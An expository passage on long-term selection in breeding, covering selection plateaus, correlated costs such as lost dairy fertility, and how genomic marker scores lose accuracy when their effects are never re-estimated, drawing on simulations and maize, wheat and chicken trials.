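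The effect of a genetic variant can depend on which other variants are present, an interaction geneticists call *epistasis*. A variant with no effect in the founders can become useful once selection has changed the rest of the genome. *From Means to QTL* cites a stretch of chicken DNA that had a major effect in one genetic background and none in another. It also reports that crosses between the high-oil and low-oil maize strains produced offspring with less oil than the midpoint between their parents, which is where they would fall if the genes were additive. Dominant low-oil variants could explain this result, but not why crosses between the high-oil strain and its own reversed branch gave more oil than the midpoint.

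Geneticists disagree about how much these interactions matter. Bruce Walsh has argued that the maize results require mutation, while Dudley objects that this argument leaves interactions out. Hill replies that interactions can't explain a response that starts from inbred animals, which have no hidden variation to release. Barton, in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* (2017), thinks their effect on the final gain may be modest. Simulation results also differ. In *Family-based selection* (2025), interactions slowed the response, but the trait reached a similar level within 100 generations. In *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture* (2026), the most complex simulated trait started slowly, gained additive variance from its interactions and had overtaken the others by generation 40.

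A change of environment can also restart progress. With nitrogen fertilizer, the gain per generation in high-protein maize nearly doubled, and realized heritability, the gain per unit of selection, rose from 0.07 to 0.12. Presumably some variants for high protein have little effect in a plant that is short of nitrogen, so the fertilizer would have made existing differences visible to the breeders. There was no unfertilized strain for comparison, but the size and timing of the change suggest that the fertilizer caused it.

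### Why a response stops

A population stops responding to selection when it runs out of genetic variation, but it can also stop while plenty remains. The trait may have reached a physical floor, such as zero oil, or the organism's physiology may not allow a more extreme value. Natural selection may also cancel the breeder's efforts if the most extreme individuals leave fewer offspring. Roberts adds that the best animals may carry two different variants of a gene. They never breed true, so selecting them preserves variation without further gain.

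Breeders can distinguish these causes by reversing selection or by stopping it:

| Cause of the plateau | After selection in the opposite direction | After selection stops |
|---|---|---|
| No variation left | No change | No change |
| Physical or physiological limit | Trait moves back | Little change, unless the extreme value is harmful |
| Opposing natural selection | Trait moves back | Trait moves back by itself |

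Groen Kennisnet's textbook page *13.4 Selection limits* recommends the reversal test for chickens that have stopped getting smaller. The Illinois reversals don't prove what halted the low maize strains, because the breeders began reversing selection well before those strains stopped responding. The strains probably reached a physical lower limit, since the low-oil strain had almost no oil left and the low-protein strain had settled at about 5% protein, which Hill takes to be near the minimum for a viable seed.

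When Yoo stopped selecting, bristle numbers dropped, which Hill links to variants that increased bristle number but reduced fitness and had not become fixed. The breeder's selection had been making these variants more common, while natural selection worked against them. A line can lose part of its gain when selection stops even if it has not reached its limit. One German line of mice selected for body weight was still growing heavier after 100 generations, although weight fell back in a branch where selection had stopped.

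Physiological constraint probably explains the late-flowering maize populations, which reached a limit within a few generations even though they kept heritable variation. The plateau in racehorses is harder to explain. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly changed since about 1950, although breeders prize the fastest stallions and studies put the heritability of racing performance at almost 50%. Hill considers a lack of selection, a lack of variation and a physiological limit, and finds none convincing. Hill's favourite explanation, that every new mutation affecting speed makes horses slower, is "also weak".

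The four long experiments on maize, flies, mice and chickens found no lasting decline under continued selection, but Roberts describes lasting declines in two lines of mice selected for large size or fast growth. One line lost 16 g of its average weight between generations 19 and 24, recovered only partly and ended roughly where it had started. An earlier investigation had ruled out an accidental cross with a smaller line and found no sign of natural selection against large mice. It suggested that the cause was an unidentified disease that affected only this line. So a target can fall for years even when breeders measure it directly, though selection may not have caused the decline in this case.

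### Costs in traits nobody selected

Starch fell in high-protein maize as well as in the high-oil strain. Between generations 67 and 99, protein rose from 228 to 269 g/kg while starch fell from 327 to 234 g/kg. This is partly because a kernel with a larger share of protein has less room for starch. The two traits also largely share a genetic basis. In a cross between the high- and low-protein strains, 40 of the 50 DNA regions that affected protein also affected starch.

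Dairy cattle are the best-known case in livestock. Hill reports that the average milk yield of American Holsteins doubled from about 6,000 to 12,000 kg over almost 50 years, and attributes about half of the rise to genetic change. Fertility fell by an estimated 1% per year over the same period. British cows became leaner, needed more inseminations per pregnancy and went longer between calves. Breeders responded by giving fertility and health more weight, which they could do because these traits still had genetic variation despite their low heritability.

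A simulated dairy herd shows how such a side effect can reverse the gain in the real target. In *Interfacing mechanistic and breeding scheme simulation to predict selection response* (2025), one breeding programme selected cows for their efficiency within a lactation, the period of milk production after a calf is born. After 20 years, the average number of lactations per cow had dropped from 5.86 to 3.77. Efficiency over the cow's whole life had risen from 37.6% to 40.4%, a smaller rise than under any of the other five breeding goals, and it then began to fall. The score remained accurate for a single lactation but didn't account for how many lactations a cow would complete.

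### Forecasts from the curve

With so many possible causes, the past course of a response is a poor guide to its future. Researchers had made twelve forecasts for the Illinois maize by extending the trends, one for each strain after 10, 28 and 50 generations. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*, found that at least nine were seriously wrong. All four of the last set failed within ten generations:

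| Strain | Forecast for generation 60 | Average of generations 59 to 61 |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 19.50% | 22.84% |
| Low protein | 4.45% | 4.96% |
| High oil | 16.10% | 14.83% |
| Low oil | 1.00% | 0.77% |

Forecasts were wrong for both strains. The high-protein strain had made no progress for about twelve generations, and the forecasters expected none. Its protein content then rose by more than three percentage points, probably in part because of the new fertilizer. An earlier forecaster had already misjudged the low-protein strain. Its protein content hardly changed for about twenty generations, which looked like a limit, and then fell steadily for more than twenty.

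The breeder's equation did little better over ten generations at a time. Leng used it to make 24 predictions, each based on the realized heritability of the preceding period. Fourteen were too high, five were too low and five were reasonably accurate.

Splitting oil content into its parts worked better. Most of the oil is in the germ, the part of the kernel that grows into a new plant, so total oil depends mainly on the germ's size and oil concentration. Leng extended the trends in both from generation 40 and got 14.9% for the high-oil strain at generation 60, which was almost exactly right. The breeder's equation gave 17.2%. For the low-oil strain, Leng's method gave 0.65%, and the actual value was 0.77%. However, these were only two predictions, and Leng made them after the outcome was known. For future generations of the high-oil strain, Leng forecast a further gain of about one percentage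 point every ten generations. At that pace the strain would have reached about 18.8% by generation 100, but it reached 22.4%.

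## Selection on marker effects estimated only once

The breeders of the Illinois maize, Yoo's flies, the running mice and the Virginia chickens measured every generation before selecting from it. Measurement is often the slowest and most expensive part of the work, and it can harm the animals. Solberg, Sonesson and colleagues (2009), in *Persistence of accuracy of genome-wide breeding values over generations*, note that fish breeders test disease resistance by infecting the siblings of selection candidates, which keeps the candidates healthy. A breeder who estimates marker effects once can select on DNA alone from then on, as fast as the species reproduces.

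### The procedure

The reference population usually has fewer animals than markers, so many different sets of marker effects would fit its measurements equally well. To produce a single set of estimates, the statistical model assumes something about the effects in advance, for example that most are small, and this assumption pulls the estimates toward zero.

Scoring a candidate then takes only arithmetic. Suppose the variants at three markers have estimated effects of +4, −1 and +2 units per copy. An animal with two copies of the first variant, one of the second and none of the third scores 8 − 1 + 0 = 7. The breeder scores every later generation with the same estimates and never measures the trait again, so the breeder could not tell from the records if the first variant's actual effect had fallen from +4 to +1.

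### Ten generations without a new measurement

The breeder simulated by Bastiaansen and colleagues followed this procedure for ten generations. To get a realistic starting population, the team first let 100 individuals mate at random for about 5,000 generations, so that associations between neighbouring DNA sites could build up. The animals had about 1,430 markers on four chromosomes, and breeding values accounted for 25% of the variation in the measured trait. The team repeated each simulation 30 times for four traits that differed in their genes:

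| Genes affecting the trait | Distribution of effects | True gain after ten generations, in genetic standard deviations | Genetic variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 34 | Three or four genes account for 90% of the variance | 2.98–3.22 | 52–71% |
| About 34 | All contribute equally | 3.44–3.80 | 20–39% |
| About 340 | A tenth of the genes account for 90% of the variance | 3.33–3.84 | 19–40% |
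| About 340 | All contribute equally | 3.26–3.72 | 26–40% |

The ranges cover three methods of estimating marker effects and two kinds of reference population. The average true breeding value rose with every combination. Accuracy ended lowest, between 0.07 and 0.10, for the trait with only three or four important genes.

The methods produced similar gains but differed more in how much genetic variation they left. A method that predicts from the overall DNA similarity between candidates and reference animals used up 19 to 26% of the genetic variance in the last three traits. One that uses the combinations of markers most closely related to the trait used up 34 to 40%. Bastiaansen and colleagues also tried taking the reference animals from five successive generations, 100 from each, because they expected associations found in a mixed group to last longer. This reduced the gain in the first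 generation by roughly 0.1 standard deviations and made no difference to accuracy in the tenth.

The table uses the breeder's equation, with a selection intensity of 1.40, to show why the gain shrank. It covers the trait with 340 equal genes, under the similarity method with reference animals from a single generation.

| Generation of the candidates | Accuracy | Genetic standard deviation | Predicted gain from selecting among them |
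|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

The actual gain was 0.91 in the first generation and averaged 0.31 over the next nine. The predicted gain falls to about a fifth of its starting value, almost entirely because accuracy drops by a factor of 4.5, while the genetic standard deviation drops by only 14%. The trait with three or four important genes lost much more of its variation, and the same calculation predicts a gain of about 0.07 standard deviations for it at generation ten.

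Much of the fall in accuracy between generations 0 and 1 occurred because the generation 0 candidates were themselves the reference animals, so their scores drew on their own measurements. With a heritability of 25%, an animal's own record alone has an accuracy of 0.50. Their offspring had no records, so their accuracy would have been lower even if every marker effect had stayed correct. The fall from about 0.36 to 0.14 over the next nine generations is a better measure of how a score loses accuracy when its marker effects are not re-estimated.

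### Causes of the lost accuracy

Selection on a score first uses up the differences that the score predicts. If true breeding values have a variance of 100 and a well-calibrated score has an accuracy of 0.60, the score predicts 0.60² of the variance, or 36 units, and leaves 64 unpredicted. Keeping the top 20% leaves parents with similar scores, whose predictable variance is only about 8 units. Their offspring inherit half of that, and the reshuffling of the parents' genes restores about half of the original 36, for a total of about 22. The 64 unpredictable units remain because the breeder did not select on them. Accuracy therefore falls from 0.60 to the square root of 22/86, or 0.51.

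In this example, one round of selection has lowered accuracy by 0.09, although no variant has disappeared and every marker is as close to its gene as before. The total variance has fallen by 14%. Bastiaansen and colleagues observed falls of 11 to 17% after the first generation when all the reference animals came from the starting generation, so the simple calculation is about right.

Over more rounds, favourable variants become fixed, meaning that every candidate carries them, so they no longer help to tell candidates apart. Suppose one large gene accounts for 50 of the 100 units of variance and the score tracks it perfectly. Many small genes account for the other 50, of which the score predicts only 5. Accuracy is then the square root of 55/100, or 0.74. Once the large gene is fixed, it can provide no further gain, and accuracy falls to the square root of 5/50, or 0.32. This explains why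 accuracy fell furthest for the simulated trait with very few important genes. Bastiaansen and colleagues note that estimating the marker effects again would not have helped much for that trait.

A marker can also become fixed while the gene beside it still varies, and it then contributes the same amount to every candidate's score. Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, found this in simulations based on the DNA of 192 barley lines from a breeding programme. Selection on markers fixed the markers faster than selection on the measured trait did, so the nearest marker that still varied was increasingly far from the gene. Favourable variants weakly associated with any marker were often lost. Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2023), in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, compared selection methods over 50 simulated generations and found that genomic selection fixed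 five times as many unfavourable variants as selection on the trait itself.

Recombination gradually weakens the association between markers and the genes they stand for. If a marker and a gene recombine in a fraction c of egg and sperm cells, their association shrinks to (1 − c)^t of its original strength after t generations. For sites on different chromosomes, c is 0.5.

| Recombination between marker and gene | Association left after 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
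|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

A marker with an estimated effect of +4 units would therefore have an actual effect of about +3.6 after ten generations if c is 1%, but only about +1.4 if c is 10%. The score uses +4 in both cases.

Dense markers reduce this problem because every gene is then likely to have a marker close to it. Solberg and colleagues estimated marker effects in 1,000 simulated animals and followed their descendants under random mating. With 800 markers per *Morgan*, a stretch of chromosome with one crossover per generation on average, accuracy fell from 0.875 in the first generation of descendants to 0.842 in the fifth. With 100 markers per Morgan, it fell from 0.679 to 0.518.

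The last row of the table also applies to information about families. If one reference family does unusually well, the model assigns favorable effects to markers that are common in that family, including markers on chromosomes that don't affect the trait. These effects are useful for a while because the markers identify the family's descendants. Suppose the family's breeding values are 8 units above average, and its members and their descendants always mate with average animals from outside the family. The children will be 4 units above average, the grandchildren 2 and the great-grandchildren 1. After ten generations the advantage is less than 0.01 units, and the family's markers are scattered over the whole population.

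This information disappears fast. In the simulation by Bastiaansen and colleagues, the accuracy of a score based on family records alone started at about 0.60, fell to between 0.22 and 0.24 in the first generation of offspring and was practically zero by the tenth. Selection speeds up the loss because breeders who select on family records choose many close relatives, and soon all the candidates have nearly the same family background.

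New mutations pose a different problem because a frozen score contains no information about them. Suppose a mutation arises in one of 500 candidates and raises the measured trait by half a standard deviation. A breeder who measures the trait and keeps the best 100 has a 37% chance of keeping an otherwise average carrier. A breeder using the old marker effects has a 20% chance, the same as for any other candidate. If the mutation were harmful, measuring the trait would reduce the carrier's chance of being kept, but the marker score would leave it at 20%.

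Mulder, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Genomic and Traditional Selection*, tested how much this matters by simulating 20 generations of selection with new mutations. The slides for a talk on this work, *Genomic selection without own phenotypes exploits new mutational variance less than BLUP*, give the average number of mutations that were still present ten generations after they arose:

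| Basis of selection | Favourable mutations | Unfavourable mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Marker score that includes the candidate's own measurement | 55.2 | 26.2 |
| The candidate's own measurement alone | 58.0 | 46.5 |
| Marker score without the candidate's own measurement | 42.7 | 39.7 |

When the candidates were not measured, favourable mutations were hardly more likely to last than unfavourable ones. A frozen score should do no better, since it leaves out measurements of all individuals born after the reference population. Over 20 generations the loss can be considerable, since mutations accounted for 10 to 30% of the response and 15 to 50% of the remaining genetic variance, depending on the basis of selection. These shares depend strongly on the assumed rate and size of mutations. According to *Estimating mutation rate and characterising single nucleotide de novo mutations in pigs*, breeders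 have mostly paid little attention to new mutations, especially in programmes that use genomic selection.

### How much each cause contributes

Bernardo (2025), in *Why does genomewide prediction become ineffective after several cycles of recurrent selection?*, simulated a maize population to rank the causes of declining prediction accuracy. The population came from a cross between two lines, and 250 genes affected the trait. In each cycle the breeder kept the best 10 of 200 plants. Accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.16 in ten cycles, much as it did in the livestock simulation.

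Bernardo then varied the conditions, for example by choosing the parents at random. Directional selection accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy, and the decay of linkage disequilibrium for nearly 30%. Random drift in gene frequencies and the number of genes had no significant effect. Neither did replacing randomly chosen markers with functional ones, which themselves affect the trait. A functional marker can't be separated from the gene, because it is the gene, but selection still uses up the differences that it predicts, so predictions based on it also become less accurate.

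In one set of simulations, Bernardo turned off crossing-over, so chromosomes passed intact from parent to offspring, and chose the parents at random. Accuracy stayed at 0.76 to 0.77 through all ten cycles, and the plants did not improve. Bernardo concludes that falling accuracy is an "inevitable price to pay for genetic gain" and that breeders need a new prediction model after several cycles.

An older simulation by Muir (2007) gave a similar result. As Jannink summarizes it, accuracy fell much faster when the breeder selected on the marker scores than when the population mated at random. Bastiaansen and colleagues attribute the rapid fall mostly to Muir's choice of a trait controlled by very few genes, because selection soon used up its genetic variance.

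Selection accounted for less of the loss in accuracy in the random-mating comparison by Bastiaansen and colleagues. For their three traits with more genes, accuracy was on average only 18% higher when they chose the parents at random. At that ratio, an accuracy of 0.14 after ten generations of selection would have been about 0.17 without it, still far below 0.63. The two studies started from different kinds of populations, which probably explains most of the disagreement. The livestock score began with the candidates' own records and a good deal of family information, both of which become less useful over time with or without selection. In a cross between two lines, all the plants have the same ancestry, so there are no family differences to lose. Bernardo also selected harder, keeping 5% of the candidates instead of 20%.

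In *Persistency of Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain in Synthetic Populations*, Müller, Schopp and Melchinger (2017) simulated maize populations founded by 2 to 32 parent lines and selected 10 of 100 plants in each cycle. Depending on the run, they selected on the marker score, at random, or on the true breeding values, which only a simulation can provide. The accuracy of the marker score fell about as fast under selection on true values as under selection on the score itself, and much faster than under random selection. So a frozen score would go out of date even if the breeder never used it and improved the population by a perfect method, which means that choosing candidates whose scores happen to be too high isn't the main cause of the lost accuracy.

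The fall in accuracy may be inevitable, but breeders can slow it. Müller and colleagues found that accuracy lasted longer when they estimated the effects from 1,000 plants instead of 250, because the model then relied less on family relationships. Raising the number of markers from about 250 to 5,000 also helped, but adding generations of random mating before the reference measurements did not increase the final gain. The extra mating broke the chromosomes into smaller pieces, which created more combinations to select from, but it also made the starting scores less accurate.

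### Where the gains end

Ten generations are too few to show whether the target eventually stops improving. Müller and colleagues selected for 30 cycles using a single set of marker effects. Accuracy fell from between 0.7 and 0.8 to about 0.1, with the largest drop after the first round of selection. The true average rose more and more slowly and had nearly levelled off by the end, because the genetic variance was nearly exhausted, the accuracy was near zero, or both. Keeping 10% of the candidates gives a selection intensity of 1.755. If accuracy is 0.1 and the genetic standard deviation has shrunk to 0.2 of its original value, the next round raises the true average by 1.755 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.035 of the original standard deviation.

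Marker selection can reach a plateau for reasons other than an outdated score. In Jannink's barley simulation, it did so after about 12 cycles, even though the breeder added new measurements to the model every other season. Jannink attributes the plateau mainly to inbreeding, which used up the genetic variance. Selection on the measured trait took two seasons per cycle instead of one and gained less at first, but after 20 seasons it was still making gains, and at a higher rate than marker selection.

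The proxy score also plateaus, because every frozen marker score has a maximum. With effects of +4, −1 and +2, the highest-scoring possible animal has two copies of the first variant, none of the second and two of the third, for a score of 12. Once all the candidates score 12, the breeder can't use the score to choose among them, even if their true breeding values still differ widely. A score based on thousands of markers also has a maximum, but the population takes far longer to reach it and may never do so if it loses some of the favoured variants first.

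Before that point, the score can rise faster than the target. Solberg and colleagues measured the difference in true breeding value associated with a one-unit difference in the score. With 100 markers per Morgan, it was 0.87 units in the first generation after the reference population and 0.68 in the fifth. With 800 markers per Morgan, it stayed slightly above 0.9. These populations mated at random, so the figures show how recombination alone can make a frozen score exaggerate differences between candidates.

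### Why the target does not fall in these models

A frozen marker score inevitably gives some variants the wrong sign, so selection makes some harmful variants more common. In the simulations, the gains still outweigh these mistakes, even in the long run, because of how the model estimates the effects.

Suppose the markers are the genes themselves and the model's prior assumption about the effects is correct. Among all variants with an estimated effect of +1, the true effects average +1. Some are +3 and some are −1, but making the whole group more common raises the target on average. This holds in every round, because in these simulations each copy of a variant always adds the same amount to the trait. In this ideal case, the average true value would rise as fast as the average score, but accuracy would fall because the candidates would differ less and less in the variants with large estimated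 effects.

When markers are only close to the genes, recombination reduces the average benefit. Each generation, it multiplies each association by a number between 0.5 and 1, so an effect of +1 can shrink toward zero but not fall below it. In a small population, chance can reverse some associations, but it strengthens others, and there is no reason for the average to become negative. The expected gain therefore shrinks toward zero, and the target levels off.

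In the simulation by Bastiaansen and colleagues, selection on the family-record score gained about 0.86 genetic standard deviations in the first generation, but the gains practically stopped after the second. In generation ten, the score's accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.02, and the total gain was about 1.3 standard deviations. The breeder therefore went on selecting for about eight generations on a score that had become almost useless.

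These curves are averages over 30 repetitions, and a single herd could decline by chance. Inbreeding reached just under 5% after ten generations of random selection. At that level, standard theory predicts that the averages of separate herds would differ by about 0.3 original genetic standard deviations, the square root of 2 × 0.048. A breeder selecting one herd on a worthless score might therefore see a modest rise or fall that was unrelated to the selection.

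### Assumptions behind the plateau

The argument assumes that the effects of variants add up. If the effect of a variant depends on the rest of the genome, it can change sign while its weight in the score stays the same. Suppose variant A adds 2 units in chromosomes without variant B and subtracts 1 unit in chromosomes with it. If B has a frequency of 10% in the reference population and is independent of A, A is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = +1.7 units on average. B is useful in its own right, so selection raises its frequency to 90%. A is now worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 units, but its weight in the score is still +1.7, so further increases in A's frequency lower the target.

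It's not clear how often this would be enough to make a whole trait decline. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* (Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues, 2022) simulated 50 generations with interactions modelled on data from yeast, and the average effects of the genes changed substantially. But a change in an effect's size is less serious than a change in its sign, because the trait declines only if the variants that now do harm outweigh all those that still do good.

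In additive models, inbreeding also does no harm to the average animal. Ten generations of selection in the livestock simulation produced inbreeding of 6 to 8% with the marker scores and about 17% with the family-record score. In real populations, many harmful variants are recessive, so they do damage only in animals with two copies, and inbreeding makes such animals more common. The simulated population stayed level when selected on a worthless score, but a real one would probably lose fertility and vigour.

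The simulations also left out traits that get worse as the selected trait improves, as the number of lactations did in the simulated dairy herd, so the plateau they show is only in the selected trait. If the target includes such a trait and the reference population was never measured for it, selection on the marker score can lower the target even while the score accurately predicts the trait it was built for.

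Finally, Bastiaansen and colleagues switched off mutation before selection began, so no new harmful variants could build up. In a real population they arise in every generation, and a breeder who relies on a frozen marker score cannot select against them. Natural selection removes variants that kill their carriers or make them infertile, but those that only slightly reduce milk yield or growth could accumulate. If harmful mutations were more common than useful ones, the target would slowly fall after the gains from the original marker effects had ended.

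## Frozen marker scores in real crops and livestock

In simulations, selecting on a frozen marker score keeps improving the target for many rounds, though by less each time. Field tests are also affected by bad summers, conflicting traits and plants that fail to set seed, but these tests are rare and short.

### Two maize populations selected on one score

Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, ran such a test twice in parallel on Petkuser Ferdinand Rot, a German *landrace* (a traditional variety that farmers maintained themselves). They wanted its young plants to grow faster without becoming taller at maturity.

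Their reference population consisted of 899 inbred lines from three landraces, 402 of them from Petkuser. They measured these lines in up to 11 environments across Europe in 2017 and 2018, estimated the marker effects and did not update them during the three rounds of selection:

1. They took the 20 Petkuser lines with the best scores and divided them alternately by rank into two groups. Two lines in one group left no offspring, so replicate 1 had ten founders and replicate 2 had eight.
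2. They crossed the founders within each group, scored about 1,000 descendants per replicate from their DNA alone and mated the best 40 or so.
3. They scored about 1,000 plants of the next generation in the same way and mated the best 30 or so.

Only the last two rounds relied entirely on the frozen score, because in the first round the team chose from 402 lines it had already measured.

To measure the effect on the target, the team produced about 100 new inbred lines from each cycle of each replicate. It grew them alongside 105 lines from the starting population, 688 lines in all, in seven German environments (each one location in one year) in 2022 and 2023.

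The first round raised early height by 1.2 to 1.4 genetic standard deviations, or 12 to 14% of the starting average. The breeder's equation predicts a gain of about 1.3 genetic standard deviations, because keeping 20 of 402 lines gives a selection intensity of about 2.06 and the score had an accuracy of 0.61 for lines in its own training data.

In replicate 2, the next two rounds added only 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations each. In replicate 1, early height did not change significantly after the first round. The predicted scores rose in both. Polzer and colleagues express predicted and realized gains in different standard deviations, so it is safer to compare the later gains with the first one:

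| Height at the later of two early growth stages | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gain, first round | 9.0 cm | 9.7 cm |
| Predicted gain, next two rounds together | 4.1 cm | 6.4 cm |
| Later gain as a share of the first, predicted | 46% | 67% |
| Later gain as a share of the first, in the field | No significant gain | About 40% |

The age of the score was only one cause of the slowdown. The team limited the number of selected plants that could descend from any one founder, which slows progress. It also favored plants with final height near the average, and this preference accounted for 20 to 30% of the variance in the selection criterion. But the predicted gains already reflect both restrictions, and the gains in the field were still smaller than predicted. Genetic variance in early height decreased, though not significantly.

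### Accuracy in selected and unselected traits

Polzer and colleagues also used the new lines to test how well the old marker effects still ranked the plants. They removed the 105 comparison lines from the training data so that no population had the advantage of its own records. The table gives the accuracy for early height at the later of the two stages, final height, and flowering time, which was not part of the selection criterion.

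| Lines from | Early height, replicates 1 / 2 | Final height, replicates 1 / 2 | Flowering time, replicates 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Cycle 1 | 0.45 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Cycle 2 | 0.24 / −0.07 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| Cycle 3 | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.50 |

Accuracy hardly changed for final height and flowering time. These traits had the same markers, matings and number of generations for recombination as early height, so the passage of time alone can't explain the drop in accuracy for early height. Polzer and colleagues attribute the drop to selection, which created marker-gene associations that the training lines lacked.

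The individual figures are very uncertain, as the 95% confidence intervals for differences between cycles were 0.38 to 0.58 units wide. In replicate 1, the apparent fall from 0.41 to 0.24 was not significant. In replicate 2, cycle 2 differed significantly from every other cycle, so the drop to about zero was probably real. The recovery to 0.39 is harder to explain, because there is no obvious reason for an ageing score to become more accurate. Polzer and colleagues suggest that the marker associations in cycle 3 resembled those in cycle 1. Consistent with this, a model trained on only the 100 lines from cycle 1 predicted cycle 3 about as well as the full old model, with an accuracy of 0.42.

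In the two cycles from which the team selected on DNA alone, accuracy was higher in replicate 1 (0.45 and 0.24) than in replicate 2 (0.28 and −0.07). Yet replicate 2 gained, while replicate 1 had no significant gain, the opposite of what the breeder's equation would have predicted. One possible reason is that the accuracies come from about 100 inbred lines per cycle, not from the 1,000 or so plants the team chose among. Final height also fell significantly in replicate 1 and rose by about 0.25 standard deviations per cycle in replicate 2. Because tall young plants tend to become tall adults, holding back final height may also have reduced early growth in replicate 1.

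Adding newer data to the training set generally improved predictions. When Polzer and colleagues added the cycle 1 lines, accuracy for early height in cycle 2 rose from 0.24 to 0.39 in replicate 1 and from −0.07 to 0.09 in replicate 2. In cycle 3, the same addition raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.33 in replicate 1 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in replicate 2. Adding only the cycle 2 lines gave 0.32 in replicate 1 but lowered accuracy from 0.39 to 0.34 in replicate 2, even though these lines were more recent.

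The added lines grew in the same years as the lines they helped to predict, which may have inflated the retrained model's measured accuracy. The years probably had little effect, since accuracy for the 105 starting lines differed by at most 0.08 between the old and new trials. More seriously, the team did this analysis afterwards and never selected plants on the retrained scores, so the results show better ranking but not how much more the maize would have gained from such selection.

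### Biomass and grain yield

In a companion paper also titled *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues (2025) applied the same scheme to biomass yield, but without a replicate. They wanted plants that would make good hybrid parents, so they crossed each line with a standard inbred line and measured the offspring. They trained the model on 419 lines, chose nine founders from the same landrace and again selected for two rounds on DNA alone.

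Yield rose by 6% in the first round and by about 2% in each of the next two. The average yield gap with seven commercial hybrids narrowed from 23% to 16%. The gain per round after the first round was statistically significant. In this case, the predicted scores agreed with the field results.

Accuracy for biomass fell from 0.67 in the starting population to 0.40 in cycle 1 and 0.30 in cycle 2, then rose to 0.49 in cycle 3, though the last figure comes from only 28 lines. Adding the cycle 1 lines to the training data raised accuracy in cycle 2 from 0.30 to 0.52, and adding the lines from cycles 1 and 2 raised it in cycle 3 from 0.49 to 0.66.

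The scores for biomass also became much more alike over successive rounds, while the true genetic variance nearly doubled in cycles 1 and 2 before returning to its starting level. Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues attribute part of the doubling to chance in the choice of lines. Even so, the plants still differed in yield after the score had lost much of its ability to distinguish them. In terms of the breeder's equation, accuracy ran low before genetic variation did.

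The contrast between selected and unselected traits was less clear in this experiment. Dry matter content was not part of the selection criterion, yet its accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.10 by cycle 3. Accuracy for flowering time, which the team tried to hold steady, fell from 0.71 to 0.24 in cycle 2 and recovered only to 0.42. Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues suspect that the laboratory procedure for making inbred lines unintentionally favoured early plants. If so, these traits were also under selection. Scores for traits that breeders do not deliberately select may therefore lose more accuracy than the first maize experiment suggests.

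Dreisigacker, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues trained a model on 1,609 wheat lines in Mexico and never updated it (*Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat*, 2023). They chose the first 60 parents mainly by measured yield and crossed them. They then selected twice on the frozen score, keeping 26 of 136 crosses the first time and 29 crosses the second. They derived inbred lines from each cycle and grew them for two years at one site, along with 17 of the original parents.

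| Lines tested | First year, t/ha | Second year, t/ha | Both years, t/ha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parents | 6.11 | 7.65 | 6.88 |
| Cycle 1 | 7.58 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Cycle 2 | 7.60 | 7.45 | 7.52 |
| Cycle 3 | 7.73 | 7.73 | 7.73 |

Dreisigacker and colleagues report a consistent gain of 12.3% over three cycles, or 0.28 t/ha per cycle. Nearly two thirds of that gain is the difference between the parents and cycle 1, the least reliable comparison in the table. The parents did very badly in the first year but better than cycles 1 and 2 in the second. If gene effects are additive, offspring should on average equal their parents, so the choice of the 60 parents can't explain why their descendants yielded more. Later selection may explain part of the difference, because the tested lines descended from crosses with fairly good scores and the team picked healthy-looking ears while developing the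 lines.

The change from cycle 1 to cycle 3 is a better test of the frozen score. Yield rose by 0.31 t/ha, about 2% per cycle, which is similar to the rate of gain in maize biomass. The increase was significant over both years combined, but most of it came from the second year, and the gain from cycle 1 to cycle 2 was not significant on its own. Average predicted yield rose at a similar rate, 0.16 t/ha per cycle over the whole experiment.

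The wheat trial tracked yield rather than the accuracy of the scores, but there is an indirect sign that the scores became less accurate. The team calculated them with four statistical models, whose scores for the original lines had an average correlation of 0.91. The correlation fell in each later cycle, so at least some of the models must have been ranking the plants less well.

In all three crop experiments, breeders selected on the frozen score alone for just two rounds. Small further gains over two rounds match the simulations' predictions, but they can't show whether the target would eventually level off or fall.

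### Chickens and pigs with later records withheld

Livestock studies cover more generations but address a narrower question. Researchers train a model on the early years of a breeding company's records, then check how well it predicts later animals whose measurements were withheld from it. During those later years, the company kept selecting with whatever information it had. Such a study measures how long a score stays accurate in a population changing under selection, but it can't show what the population would have gained if the company had relied on the old score.

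The accuracy figures are still informative. In the maize simulations by Müller and colleagues, a marker score lost accuracy about as fast when breeders selected on true breeding values as when they selected on the score itself. A company that keeps its scores up to date is somewhere between these two cases.

In *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011) studied 16 traits in a line of brown-egg laying hens. The breeding company selected the birds on pedigree-based breeding values in the early generations, and then on updated marker scores combined with the birds' own measurements. A model trained on the first generation of records had an average accuracy of 0.43 in the next generation and 0.33 in the one after. Retraining with one more generation of records raised the 0.33 to 0.49.

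A model trained on two generations, with 777 genotyped birds, still had useful accuracy five generations later, while pedigree-based predictions for some traits were practically worthless after more than three generations. The model's accuracy after five generations was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the method, for the four traits that seemed to depend on the fewest genes, but only 0.23 to 0.24 for the four that seemed to depend on the most.

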